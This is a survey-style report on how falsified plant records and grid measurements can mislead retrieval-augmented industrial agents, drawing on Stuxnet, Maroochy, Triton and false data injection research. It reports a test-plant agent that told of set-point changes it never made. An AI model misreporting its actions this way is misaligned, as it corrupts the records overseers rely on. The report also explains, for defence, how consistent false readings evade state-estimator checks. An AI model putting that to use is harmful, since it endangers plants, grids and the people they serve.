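# Falsified operational history and the decisions of retrieval-augmented agents

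## What is operational history, and how do agents use it?

Operational history is an industrial plant's stored record of past measurements, alarms, commands, maintenance notes and incident reports. Engineers have long used these records to work out why a machine stopped or when a pump will need repair. They have recently begun to give some of this work to agents, which are language models that call software tools and then recommend or take an action. An agent at a power plant may look up old valve positions to explain a shutdown, and one that runs an air handler may look up the last hour of temperatures before it changes a setting. Both rely on records that they did not make and usually cannot check against the equipment.

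### The path of a reading

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook for computers that sense or control physical processes, describes the basic control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and operates a valve, pump or breaker accordingly. A supervisory system polls the controllers at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are five and sixty seconds), shows the values on the operators' screens and sends down new set points. It also logs the data it collects, and the log goes to the historian, a database that stores the plant's measurements and events with their times.

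The chain from a sensor to the historian can be short. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a small water treatment plant with six stages, a controller for each, and 68 sensors and actuators. A level sensor on the first tank reports to that stage's controller, which shares a network with the supervisory workstation, the operators' screen and the historian. Attackers can reach this plant through the network at every level, and someone standing beside the tank can tamper with the sensor or pull out its wire.

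Most people who can alter a reading have an ordinary reason to do so. Technicians recalibrate the sensor. Engineers load the controller's code from the workstation and set its parameters, which can include the scale that converts a raw count into metres. Operators change set points, and whoever sets the alarm thresholds determines which events enter the history. On a power grid, a state estimator (a program that computes the most likely condition of a system from many noisy measurements) may also process the readings before anyone acts on them.

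The historian is also designed to allow changes. The OPC Foundation, which publishes widely used standards for exchanging industrial data, requires a historian to store a time with each value and to return what a live subscriber would have seen. The same standard allows later corrections, because sensors fail, connections drop, instruments drift out of calibration, and better values sometimes arrive from another source. Under the OPC Foundation's *HistoryUpdate* specification, a user with permission can insert, replace or delete stored values and events. A historian can track these edits by keeping the original value and recording who changed it. Laboratory results added in bulk with past timestamps need no modification record when they are first inserted. A stored number may therefore be a measurement, a correction or a late addition, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

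Finally, the data goes to the business network. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and their targets, notes that historians often form a hierarchy, with lower-level ones feeding a plant-wide one, and that they commonly need access from the corporate side because analysts there use the data. Many vendors therefore built their software to copy data outward, so that business systems don't have to connect to the plant. According to guidance on AI in such plants from nine government agencies led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, most language models also work on the business network, typically on exported data. By the time an agent there reads a tank level, the value may have passed through a sensor, a controller, a supervisory server, two historians and an export job, and somebody had authority to change it at each of them.

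### Numbers, text and configuration

Most operational history consists of numerical series. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for industrial agents, supplies 2.3 million sensor points from four chillers and two air handlers. In one task, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the stored power readings for the preceding days are all exactly zero. To earn full marks, it must answer that the chiller was not running and that there is therefore not enough data for a forecast. That is a sensible reading, but the agent has to take much on trust, because a dead meter or someone overwriting the series would produce the same zeros.

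Operational history also includes text about events and maintenance, such as the same benchmark's 4,200 work orders covering eleven years. Zhou and Patel (2026) report in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* that people write many such records by hand, in jargon, without category labels and sometimes without all the facts. To make the records usable, Zhou and Patel drew up 137 standard failure and maintenance codes with a language model's help, then labelled the old work orders with them. Their agent counts and forecasts from these labels, so a mistaken label would be a small, unintentional falsehood in the history.

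Configuration records, such as meter labels, units, wiring and logic diagrams, equipment lists and network maps, determine what every reading means. They are easy to overlook because they contain no readings. If the labels of two flow meters are swapped, each stored number is still a genuine measurement, but any conclusion about inflow is wrong.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, measured how heavily agents rely on this material. They gave four language models nine tasks replayed from the records of a test plant at their institute, the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which supplies the very dry air that industrial dry rooms need. They then counted how often each model avoided the most plausible mistake. With only controller addresses and raw integers, the models nearly always made that mistake. Adding names, units and quality flags raised the avoidance rate by 54.6 percentage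 points, to about 60 percent. Adding a description of the plant, with each sensor's known faults and the lessons of past incidents, raised it to about 80 percent. One task depended on a humidity point whose label suggests the wrong location, so labels can mislead an agent even when nobody has falsified the records.

### How an agent gets at the records

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model uses documents or data fetched for the task to answer or act. Typically, a program first splits the documents into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts each question the same way, picks the few passages with the closest numbers and puts them in the language model's prompt with the question. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial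 Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) applies RAG to machine monitoring. Its database holds analysts' annotations, the structure of each machine and sensor recordings, and an analyst with a puzzling fault can ask for similar past cases instead of looking through hundreds of recordings.

Querying a historian differs from searching. The program names a tag, which is the label of one measured point, and a start and end time. The historian returns whatever it holds for that point in that interval. In the OPC Foundation's worked example, a historian holds one value for each minute from 5:00 to 5:06, except 5:01 and 5:04. A request for 5:01 to 5:04 returns the values at 5:02 and 5:03, plus the neighbours at 5:00 and 5:05 if the caller wants the bounds. The historian does not rank the results, and the wording of the user's question does not affect them once the program has fixed the tag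 and times. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026), a survey, also lists structured database access and search as separate families of tools.

Because of this difference, a falsifier has to make a false maintenance note rank above enough true ones to be among the closest passages. A false reading doesn't have to outrank anything, because it is the only value stored for its tag and hour, and every agent that queries that tag and hour receives it.

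Agents combine both methods in a loop. In the version Patel and colleagues describe, a program puts the user's question in the agent's working memory. The model then writes a short piece of reasoning and chooses a tool (*think*), and the program runs the tool (*act*) and adds a condensed result to memory (*observe*). The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit, and a final call turns the accumulated results into an answer. In their sample trace, the user asks for two chilled-water temperatures for one chiller over three hours on an evening in July 2016. The model passes the request to a data-fetching tool, which reports 25 observations and the location of a file. The dates in that reply are from 2025. This is probably a mistake in preparing the example, but it's useful to notice because the tool's message reports finding 25 observations without flagging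 the mismatch.

A model that can choose its tools may never consult the operational history. Joo and Kim put their plant's operating journal behind a search tool, and the models called it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials; two of the four models never did. In two tasks, they removed the relevant lesson from the prompt but left it in the journal, and scores fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is roughly full marks. Scores recovered when they put the journal entry into the prompt. These results suggest that a false statement in a plant's standing description would influence every task, while the same statement in a journal might go unread for years. This is an inference, however, because Joo and Kim supplied only true lessons.

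### One agent that advises and one that acts

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant from the manufacturer GE Vernova that engineers at two gas power plants use mainly after an emergency shutdown, or trip. It can read the alarm server and the historian but cannot write to the control system. Its main source is a map of the control logic, built from the engineering software's export and rebuilt whenever the configuration changes. At one site, the map has about 221,000 nodes. In an earlier prototype, the language model chose its own lookups. It made as many as 31 per question and occasionally answered without making any. In the deployed version, fixed code does the retrieval. The model does little more than interpret questions that simple rules can't interpret and explain the results.

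Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 to show how the parts fit together. The logic map showed that the alarm fires when a valve's measured position disagrees with its commanded position. The map cannot show what happened that day, so a separate function retrieved archived historian values. The command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel take this as confirmation that the valve did not move, but it confirms only that the stored position did not change. If the stored positions had been false, the same accurate map and retrieval process would have produced a confident account of the wrong fault.

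Joo and Kim's agent can change a plant's settings, and for diagnosis it has read-only tools for current values, time series, statistics and the log of past control actions. It learns about the plant from an "ontology tower", a structured description of this one system. The tower has 42 tags at its base and the quantities computed from them above, each linked to the assumptions behind it. These links show how far a wrong belief would spread. For example, six of the sixteen computed quantities depend on trusting two flow sensors that still await re-verification. In live runs, the agent changed a set point to raise the humidity or temperature of the plant's air, and a fixed program checked every command. The agent brought the air into the target band in 12 of 14 runs.

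The live runs also produced false history without an attacker. In at least four of them, the agent reported changes that it had not made. During one stretch of more than three hours, it issued no commands but reported five changes, four of them with values it said it had read back from the plant. The safety program kept its own log of commands in these runs, but a plant that used the agent's messages as its operating record would store false entries that the next agent could retrieve.

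Most published systems are closer to the GE Vernova assistant. Zhou and Patel's agent recommends work orders. According to a conference listing in AVEVA's *Power & Utilities*, engineers at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have connected AI agents to the tags, time series and event records of a commercial historian to improve gas turbine monitoring. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, recommends advisory roles under human review and still treats direct closed-loop control as a research topic. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) finds fairly strong evidence for computer network agents that read and diagnose, but weaker evidence as agents gain the power to make changes. A false record is less dangerous when an agent only advises, but it can still cause harm because the engineer who receives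 the advice may be looking at the same historian.

### A tank and a question

A tank has straight walls and a cross-section of 50 m². Separate meters measure its inflow and outflow, and a sensor measures its level. The historian's data for the past six hours show an average inflow of 120 m³/h, an average outflow of 100 m³/h and a 0.4 m rise in level. An operator asks an agent whether the inflow can be increased. The agent queries the three tags for those six hours, perhaps searches the maintenance notes for mentions of the tank, looks up its overflow height, and answers.

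If the level record is false and the tank is fuller than the history shows, an agent can reason soundly from the record and still recommend more inflow. NIST's guide already lists inaccurate information sent to operators, whether to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke a harmful action, among the incidents a plant may face, and an agent can receive the same information in the operator's place. Much of the public discussion of attacks on language models concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that the model will read. Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence as a separate threat. A filter that scans retrieved material for hidden commands would find nothing in the false level record, because it consists of a tag, a time and a number.

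## Has plant data been falsified in practice?

Attackers have fed false live data to operators and control computers at working plants since at least 2000, and US agencies reported new cases in 2026. There is less evidence of attackers falsifying stored records. Researchers have rewritten a historian's contents in a laboratory, but the attackers in the real incidents below targeted live data, commands and controllers' programs rather than stored records. None of these incidents involved an AI agent.

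### The Maroochy sewage spill

In early 2000, Vitek Boden drove around Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, with a radio and a stolen pumping station computer, sending the sewerage system messages that appeared to come from genuine stations. The system had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that exchanged data and commands with a central computer by radio. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe the resulting faults from court records: pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. Boden had supervised the system's installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, before resigning, and the council had then declined to hire him.

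Everyone first suspected the equipment. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022), Hunter Watertech's engineers reinstalled and checked the system without curing the faults, and could see little of what was happening because the system kept no log. When an investigator named Yager began recording the radio traffic, the false messages seemed to come from station 14, but he went there and found it working properly. He then renumbered the real station as 3 without the intruder's knowledge, so any message still arriving from "14" had to be false. The intruder soon switched to another number, but by then Yager had proved that the messages were false.

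On 26 March a pumping station overflowed. Over the course of the attacks, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, clean-up and security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Boden also sent commands, and the staff already knew that the central computer had lost control and were running pumps by hand, so false data alone did not cause the spill. Maroochy is better evidence that false messages can delay a diagnosis, here by weeks, than that they can hide a spill from operators.

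Even with the genuine log, a person or an agent would have struggled to tell sabotage from repair without the engineers' testimony. At the trial, Boden pointed to identical messages sent from three different addresses on the same day. Two engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent the messages from two of those addresses while trying to repair the damage. The court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss list his appeal as rejected, but Queensland Judgments, a case-law database, shows that the Court of Appeal set aside six of his thirty convictions in May 2002 and left the sentence in place.

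### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious program that targeted the industrial controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that are easily damaged by high gas pressure or the wrong speed. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found that the code contained two separate attacks, each of which falsified data in a different way.

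The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. Before the attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while the attack ran. The operators' screens, the alarm software and the plant's control code all received the recording. The control code kept running, but its commands had no effect. Langner also infers, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet falsified the calibration of pressure sensors so that separate pressure controllers would treat any reading as normal.

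The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed by about a third for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before bringing them back up. The program suspended the controller's normal code during the attack, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any monitoring screen that read them would have shown the values from just before the attack. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked right. Many accounts say that this attack also replayed recorded values, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He thinks experienced staff could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. The sound would have been useful evidence because it did not pass through the infected controller.

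The physical damage from Stuxnet is less certain than the deception. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would account for. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that the plant used the types of motor drive that the program looks for. Iran's president said a software attack had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during this period, so the production records would not have shown a serious fault.

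A historian that logged the infected controllers during either attack would have stored the replayed or frozen values as ordinary measurements. This is an inference from how historians collect data, not a finding from Natanz. It suggests that an attacker can falsify the history without touching the archive, by falsifying the live data that the historian saves.

### Triton and the 2026 attacks on US controllers

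In 2017, malware called Triton infected the safety system of a refinery that Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) identifies as Petro Rabigh. A safety system is a separate set of controllers that shuts a process down when conditions become dangerous. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a 2021 indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally". Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The alleged plan to deceive operators failed, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

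The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies and updated in July, describes attacks that changed the data on operators' displays. Since at least March 2026, a group that the agencies link to Iran has disrupted internet-connected controllers at government, water and energy sites. The group also changed project files, which hold a controller's program and settings. Some of the changes disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the new program kept the controller's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The advisory reports no injuries or spills, and does not give the number of sites or the values that operators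 saw.

It also leaves open whether the false values reached any historian. If a controller produced them, a historian that collected data from that controller would have stored them. If the attackers changed only the display, the historian may still hold the true readings, and comparing those with the display would reveal the deception.

The altered project files are a more direct problem for agents. An assistant like GE Vernova's, which gets its map of the control logic from exported configuration, would probably describe an attacker's logic as the plant's own. The FBI advises operators to compare running programs with known good copies, and to check backups for malicious logic before restoring them, since an attacker may already have altered the backups too.

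### MITRE's "Manipulation of View"

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for industrial control systems lists *Manipulation of View* (2020) under "impact", the category for the harm an attacker does. In this technique, the attacker alters the information that reaches operators or controllers, for a short time or a long one, so that the process may be in a very different state from the one they see. MITRE gives Stuxnet and Industroyer as examples. Industroyer is malware for attacking power grids, and it can send a false out-of-limits status that misleads operators about their protective relays.

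The catalogue has separate entries for attacks that remove information. Idaho National Laboratory applies several of these to Maroochy, including alarm suppression and loss of view, as well as an entry for false reporting messages. Missing data gives an agent a reason to stop and ask, which a complete and plausible false series does not.

MITRE warns that operators who believe false data may issue commands that cause a failure. At Natanz, the false data instead gave operators no reason to act. An agent could make either mistake. In the tank example, a record that understates the level could lead an agent to increase the inflow, and could also lead a monitoring agent to overlook a tank that is about to overflow.

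MITRE also says, in a single sentence, that business analysis systems can receive inaccurate data, "leading to bad management decisions". Neither of the two examples illustrates this, but it is the part of the entry that best fits today's agents, since most of them work on exported data in the business network. A manager has time to question a bad analysis, whereas an agent with permission to change set points could act on the same data within minutes.

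### Changing the stored record

In 2023, the security company Claroty reported that its research group, Team82, had taken control of a plant data server and modified its historical records. The server ran GE's Proficy Historian, a widely used product, in a laboratory network that stood in for a pharmaceutical factory. The researchers found five security flaws in the product. They needed to reach the server over a network but did not need a valid password. GE fixed the flaws in its 2023 version and released updates for the affected older versions.

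The US advisory *GE Digital Proficy Historian*, published by CISA, rates the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and describes the attack as remote and of low complexity. At the time, CISA knew of no public exploits for these flaws. Its risk summary covers crashes and an intruder running code on the server, but not false records. For an agent that relies on the historian, false records could be worse than a crash, because a crash at least makes the data visibly unavailable.

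Claroty also warned that altered data could disrupt production or damage equipment. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Exploit GE Historian Vulnerabilities for ICS Espionage, Disruption* rightly calls these scenarios theoretical. The laboratory work showed that an outsider could rewrite the records in one major product before GE patched it, but not that the changes would have gone unnoticed in a factory where staff could compare them with paper batch sheets or a second database. An attacker may not need a security flaw, though. A trusted insider, as Boden had recently been, could use the editing function that the OPC Foundation's standard provides for ordinary corrections.

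MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry on false reporting messages, recommends an alert when an unrecognised program overwrites a device's values in a historian. It also recommends comparing a device's reports with an independent measurement. The only incident it lists is Maroochy, where the false messages travelled by radio and no historian was involved.

A 2025 disclosure extends the concern to solar power equipment outside industrial plants. Forescout (2025), a security company, announced 46 new vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, three of the world's ten leading makers of inverters, which convert a solar panel's output into current for the grid. Forescout also catalogued 93 previously known vulnerabilities. According to a reposted news article, techwormom.pages.dev's *46 critical flaws found in solar inverters models of leading brands*, some of the new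 flaws could have let attackers run commands on inverters or in the makers' cloud platforms, and the makers have since fixed them.

Forescout's main concern was that attackers could take control of many inverters and destabilise the grid. It did not demonstrate falsified output records, so its disclosure is weaker evidence of falsification than Claroty's experiment. But an intruder who can run commands on a platform that collects readings may well be able to change those readings. A grid operator's agent that retrieved solar output from such a platform would depend on a company whose security the operator does not control.

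### Has falsified history deceived an AI agent?

In these cases, the falsified data deceived operators, alarm software and control code. Even the FBI advisory, updated in July 2026, does not mention AI agents. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers fed manipulated telemetry to agents that manage computer systems. Those experiments belong with the research on poisoned records.

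A lack of public cases would not be very reassuring. Agents are new to industrial plants and most of them only advise, so if one gave bad advice because of a false record, the accident might look like an engineer's mistake. To find the real cause, investigators would need to know what the agent had retrieved and whether it was true. At Maroochy, engineers had no log at first and took weeks to confirm that a person was causing the faults. Stuxnet took longer to identify. Langner recounts that someone submitted a sample of the early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was at the time.

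## Why can false measurements pass a state estimator's checks?

A state estimator checks whether a power grid's readings agree with one another and with a model of the grid, but it cannot check whether they are true. If someone alters several readings so that they still agree, the estimator will report a false condition for the grid. An agent that looks up the grid's condition may retrieve this false estimate rather than the raw readings.

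### From readings to an estimate

Grid operators need to know the voltage at every bus, which is a junction where lines, generators and loads meet. Many meters measure other quantities, such as the power flowing along a line, which depends on the voltages at both ends. The state estimator uses the readings to estimate the voltages. Control-room staff use these estimates to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and may change a generator's output in response.

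Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a common simplification, the "DC" model, in which readings depend on the state in a linear way:

z = Hx + e

- z is the list of m meter readings.
- x is the list of n unknown quantities that make up the state. In the DC model these are voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus relative to a reference bus.
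- H is a matrix with m rows and n columns. It gives the reading that each meter should show for any state, and it depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.
- e is the list of measurement errors.

The method needs at least as many readings as unknowns, and the surplus, m − n, is the redundancy. Weighted least squares picks the state that fits the readings best. It minimises J(x), the sum over all meters of (zᵢ − Hᵢx)²/σᵢ², where Hᵢ is row i of H and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error expected from meter i. The solution is

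x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where x̂ is the estimated state, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ². Precise meters therefore count for more. The residuals, r = z − Hx̂, are the differences between the actual readings and those that the estimated state implies.

Bad-data detection relies on these residuals. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the expected spread, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers choose a false-alarm rate, α, and use this distribution to find the threshold that J(x̂) would exceed at that rate if the readings contained only such errors. A higher value raises an alarm.

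The chi-square test does not identify the faulty meter, so many estimators use the largest normalised residual test. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes a version in which the program divides the size of each residual by √Ωᵢᵢ, the residual's expected standard deviation. Here Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ, and R is the diagonal matrix of the error variances σᵢ². If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the corresponding reading. It can then estimate the state again and repeat the test until the remaining readings pass.

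Three meters that measure the same quantity, each with a σ of 0.1, can illustrate both tests. H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the readings. With two degrees of freedom and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the chi-square threshold is 5.99.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J(x̂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 2 | Passes |
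| 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.0 | 2.0, −0.9, −1.1 | 602 | Alarm; the program deletes the false reading |
| 13.0, 13.1, 9.9 | 12.0 | 1.0, 1.1, −2.1 | 662 | Alarm; the program deletes the true reading |
| 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 | 13.0 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 2 | Passes |

One false reading stands out, and deleting it brings the estimate back to 10.0. Two false readings that agree also set off the alarm, but the accurate meter now has the largest residual, so the program deletes its reading and estimates 13.05. When all three readings rise by 3, the residuals do not change. The tests also tolerate small errors. The first meter alone could read about 0.24 too high without triggering the chi-square alarm.

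### Why a consistent falsehood leaves no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved the general result. Suppose someone adds a list of amounts a to the readings z, so that the estimator receives z + a. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the residuals do not change, so the falsified readings will pass if the original readings did.

Adding Hc to the readings z shifts the estimate x̂ by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which equals c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c). The two Hc terms cancel, leaving the original residual, z − Hx̂. In the three-meter example, c is 3 and Hc is the list 3, 3, 3.

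Hc is the change in the readings that a real change of c in the grid's state would cause. The estimator has to accept real changes, or it would raise an alarm whenever demand rose, so it also accepts false readings that imitate them. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the residuals are no larger than those of genuine data.

Power engineers already knew that several related errors could mislead the largest-residual test, and they had developed methods for identifying them. But Liu and colleagues point out that those methods also rely on a large residual to detect that anything is wrong. False data that leave the residual unchanged therefore don't trigger these methods.

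To use this result, an attacker must know H, which requires knowing which lines are in service and what their electrical properties are. The attacker must also be able to alter every reading for which Hc is not zero, whether at the meter, on the way to the control centre or in the computers that store the readings. Liu and colleagues call these "strong requirements". Utilities normally keep the current configuration inside their control centres, and many of the meters are in guarded substations.

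Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) measured how many meters an attacker would need to falsify in five standard model grids, known as IEEE test systems, with between 9 and 300 buses. In every grid, false values at four meters were enough to introduce some undetected error. The number is small because each meter's reading depends only on conditions nearby, so a local change in the state affects few meters. In the 300-bus system, which has 1,122 meters, introducing a specific error in one chosen quantity usually required falsifying about ten meters and never more than 27. These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to falsify. An attacker limited to a random selection would need about 30 to 70 percent of the meters for a reasonable chance of success.

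### A trial on control-room software

A proof about a linear model does not establish how working software will behave, so in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested a real control-centre package on a simulated grid with 14 substations. They changed the measurements directly in the software's database, so the trial is especially relevant to false records.

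The attack targeted the power flow on one line, where the true value was −14.8 MW (the sign gives the direction). When only that reading was altered, the estimator missed errors of up to 20 MW, but above 30 MW it detected the false reading and removed it. When seven readings from five substations were altered to be consistent with one another, the estimator raised no bad-data alarm even when the target was wrong by 150 MW, more than half of the line's nominal value of 260 MW. It estimated the flow at 137.5 MW. At 200 MW the estimator could not find a solution, which operators would at least notice.

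The false estimate also affected the package's check for equipment failures that would endanger the grid. The check produced 2 warnings with true data and 27 with the 150 MW error. An operator might have taken corrective action against dangers that didn't exist.

An attacker could falsify about a third of the measurements by altering only three or four readings, including the target, but for some measurements no consistent alteration was possible. The difference arose partly because Teixeira and colleagues assumed an attacker could not change values fixed by physics, such as zero net power at a bus with no load or generator. They also concede that anyone with the access and knowledge they assumed could probably do worse things to a grid.

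### Do real grids make it harder?

Real grids differ from the linear model in ways that might protect them. The power on a line depends on the product of two voltages and on the sine and cosine of an angle, so many control centres use a nonlinear "AC" estimator. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, agree that such an estimator will catch false data built on the linear model if the error is large enough. The 150 MW result suggests that the error may need to be very large, although it comes from one line on one model grid.

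False readings still pass under the nonlinear AC equations if they match what those equations give for some other possible state. Liang and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the readings in one small area, and knows that area's layout, can work out enough about local conditions to keep the false data consistent. In their simulation of a 24-bus grid, the false data led the control centre to reschedule its generators in a way that overloaded a line, while the apparent changes in demand remained moderate.

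H changes when operators switch lines in and out for maintenance or equipment fails, so an attacker's outdated knowledge of it can sometimes expose false data. But Teixeira and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a change in one part of the grid does not expose false data in another. H also comes from stored configuration, which can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2019) list an incorrect record of the grid's layout among the causes of bad data, and such an error can make accurate readings look faulty.

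Later research also describes attacks that work without full knowledge of H. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (Basumallik, 2020) covers studies in which the attacker had incomplete information about the grid, and others in which the attacker inferred its structure from past measurements. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Reda, Anwar and Mahmood, 2021) treats the second approach, called "blind", as one of the two main strategies in the literature. Blind attacks give utilities a reason to keep operational history confidential as well as correct, since a stolen copy could help someone make false readings more convincing.

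Control room operators are another safeguard. Liu and colleagues expect that experienced operators may spot anomalies that the software misses, and Liang and colleagues assume that operators would notice a large departure from normal demand. An agent in the same role would have to learn what demand is normal from stored records, so this safeguard would be much weaker if those records were false too.

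### The 2026 limit on residual tests

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains why better residual tests do not solve the problem. A full set of meter readings can be treated as a single point in a space with one dimension for each meter. Most points in this space are physically impossible. The possible ones form a curved surface that Xiao and Weng call the measurement manifold. If each axis is scaled by its meter's expected error, the minimised J is the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface.

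In the three-meter example, the surface is the straight line on which all three readings are equal. Changing one reading moves the point away from the line and raises J, but raising all three equally moves the point along the line and leaves J unchanged. A residual test measures how far the readings are from the nearest possible state, not whether that state is the real one.

Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on simulated measurement histories from six model grids with 14 to 200 buses to find out how much an attacker would need to know. They gave it the general form of the AC equations but not the layout or line properties of any particular grid. The false readings it produced passed the chi-square test at least as often as honest readings should, given the test's chosen false-alarm rate.

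Xiao and Weng also tried a detector that learned from data what normal readings look like. It missed 96.9 percent of the false readings at the standard size of error, while the chi-square test missed 95.1 percent. They attribute this to the learned detector's lack of an explicit physical model. An AI monitor trained on plant history may therefore fail to catch what the chi-square test misses.

The chi-square test caught more of the false readings when the researchers cut the training history from 1,440 samples to 144. It also caught more as they reduced the number of meters the attacker could alter, and detection improved sharply below a certain number. Making the errors thirty times larger lowered the share that passed only from 97.0 to 92.4 percent. All of these results came from simulations, so the exact rates may not carry over to a working grid, but the geometric argument does not depend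 on those rates.

The limit applies to tests that judge one set of readings by its physical consistency. Other evidence can still expose a falsehood, such as readings the attacker cannot alter or how the grid changes over time. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) describes a method that does not rely on a single snapshot. In tests on grids from 30 to more than 3,000 buses, it cut the estimation error under targeted false data by over 70 percent. Some error remained, and any method that draws on earlier records depends on those records being true.

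False readings generated from learned patterns in data also imitate real ones imperfectly, and a detector with better knowledge of the grid can use the flaws to identify them. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds constraints derived from closed loops in the network's layout. On model grids with 14 to 118 buses, detection with these constraints separated false readings from normal ones better than purely data-driven detection did. This is compatible with Xiao and Weng's result, because false readings that satisfied every constraint exactly would still pass.

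### Readings that nothing else checks

A single false reading can pass the checks if the measurement is critical, meaning that losing it would leave part of the state undetermined. The estimator has no other evidence about that part, so it fits the reading exactly, and the residual is zero whatever its value. If only one of the three meters in the example existed, a reading of 13.0 would give an estimate of 13.0 and a residual of 0. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) states that a residual test cannot establish whether a critical meter is faulty.

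If two meters read 10.0 and 13.0, the estimate would be 11.5 and the residuals −1.5 and 1.5. The residuals show that the meters disagree, but because they are the same size, the test can't be used to determine which meter is wrong. The 2012 paper describes this as bad data that engineers can detect but not identify. It also extends the idea to larger groups called critical k-tuples, which are sets of k measurements whose joint loss would leave the state undetermined.

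If a group of readings is the only evidence about some part of the state, an attacker can change them together, in proportions that satisfy a = Hc, without creating an inconsistency with the other readings. The three meters in the example form such a group. A critical measurement is the extreme case, a group of one, so the attacker needs to alter only one reading. Adding a meter can remove this weakness by providing another reading to check the critical one against.

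### When past data stand in for meters

The high-voltage transmission grid has many more readings than unknowns, but local distribution grids, which carry power from substations to homes and businesses, usually have too few readings. *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems* (2018) describes distribution grids as generally under-determined and warns that residual tests can fail when redundancy is low.

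Engineers fill gaps in the meter data with pseudo-measurements so that the estimator can produce a result. The estimator uses these values as readings, although no meter took them at that moment. Some are very reliable, such as the zero net power at a bus with no load or generator attached. Most represent unmetered loads and are usually derived from standard profiles or past consumption. A false record can therefore affect the estimate of the grid's present condition even if every live meter is accurate.

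The designs differ in how directly they use history. *Layered Based Augmented Complex Kalman Filter for Fast Forecasting-Aided State Estimation* (2018) uses the previous day's data as pseudo-measurements. Its bad-data check covers only metered currents and voltages, so the previous day's data bypasses it. *Robust Medium-Voltage Distribution System State Estimation using Multi-Source Data* forecasts loads from historical smart-meter readings, but it also uses live readings where it can, because they are more accurate.

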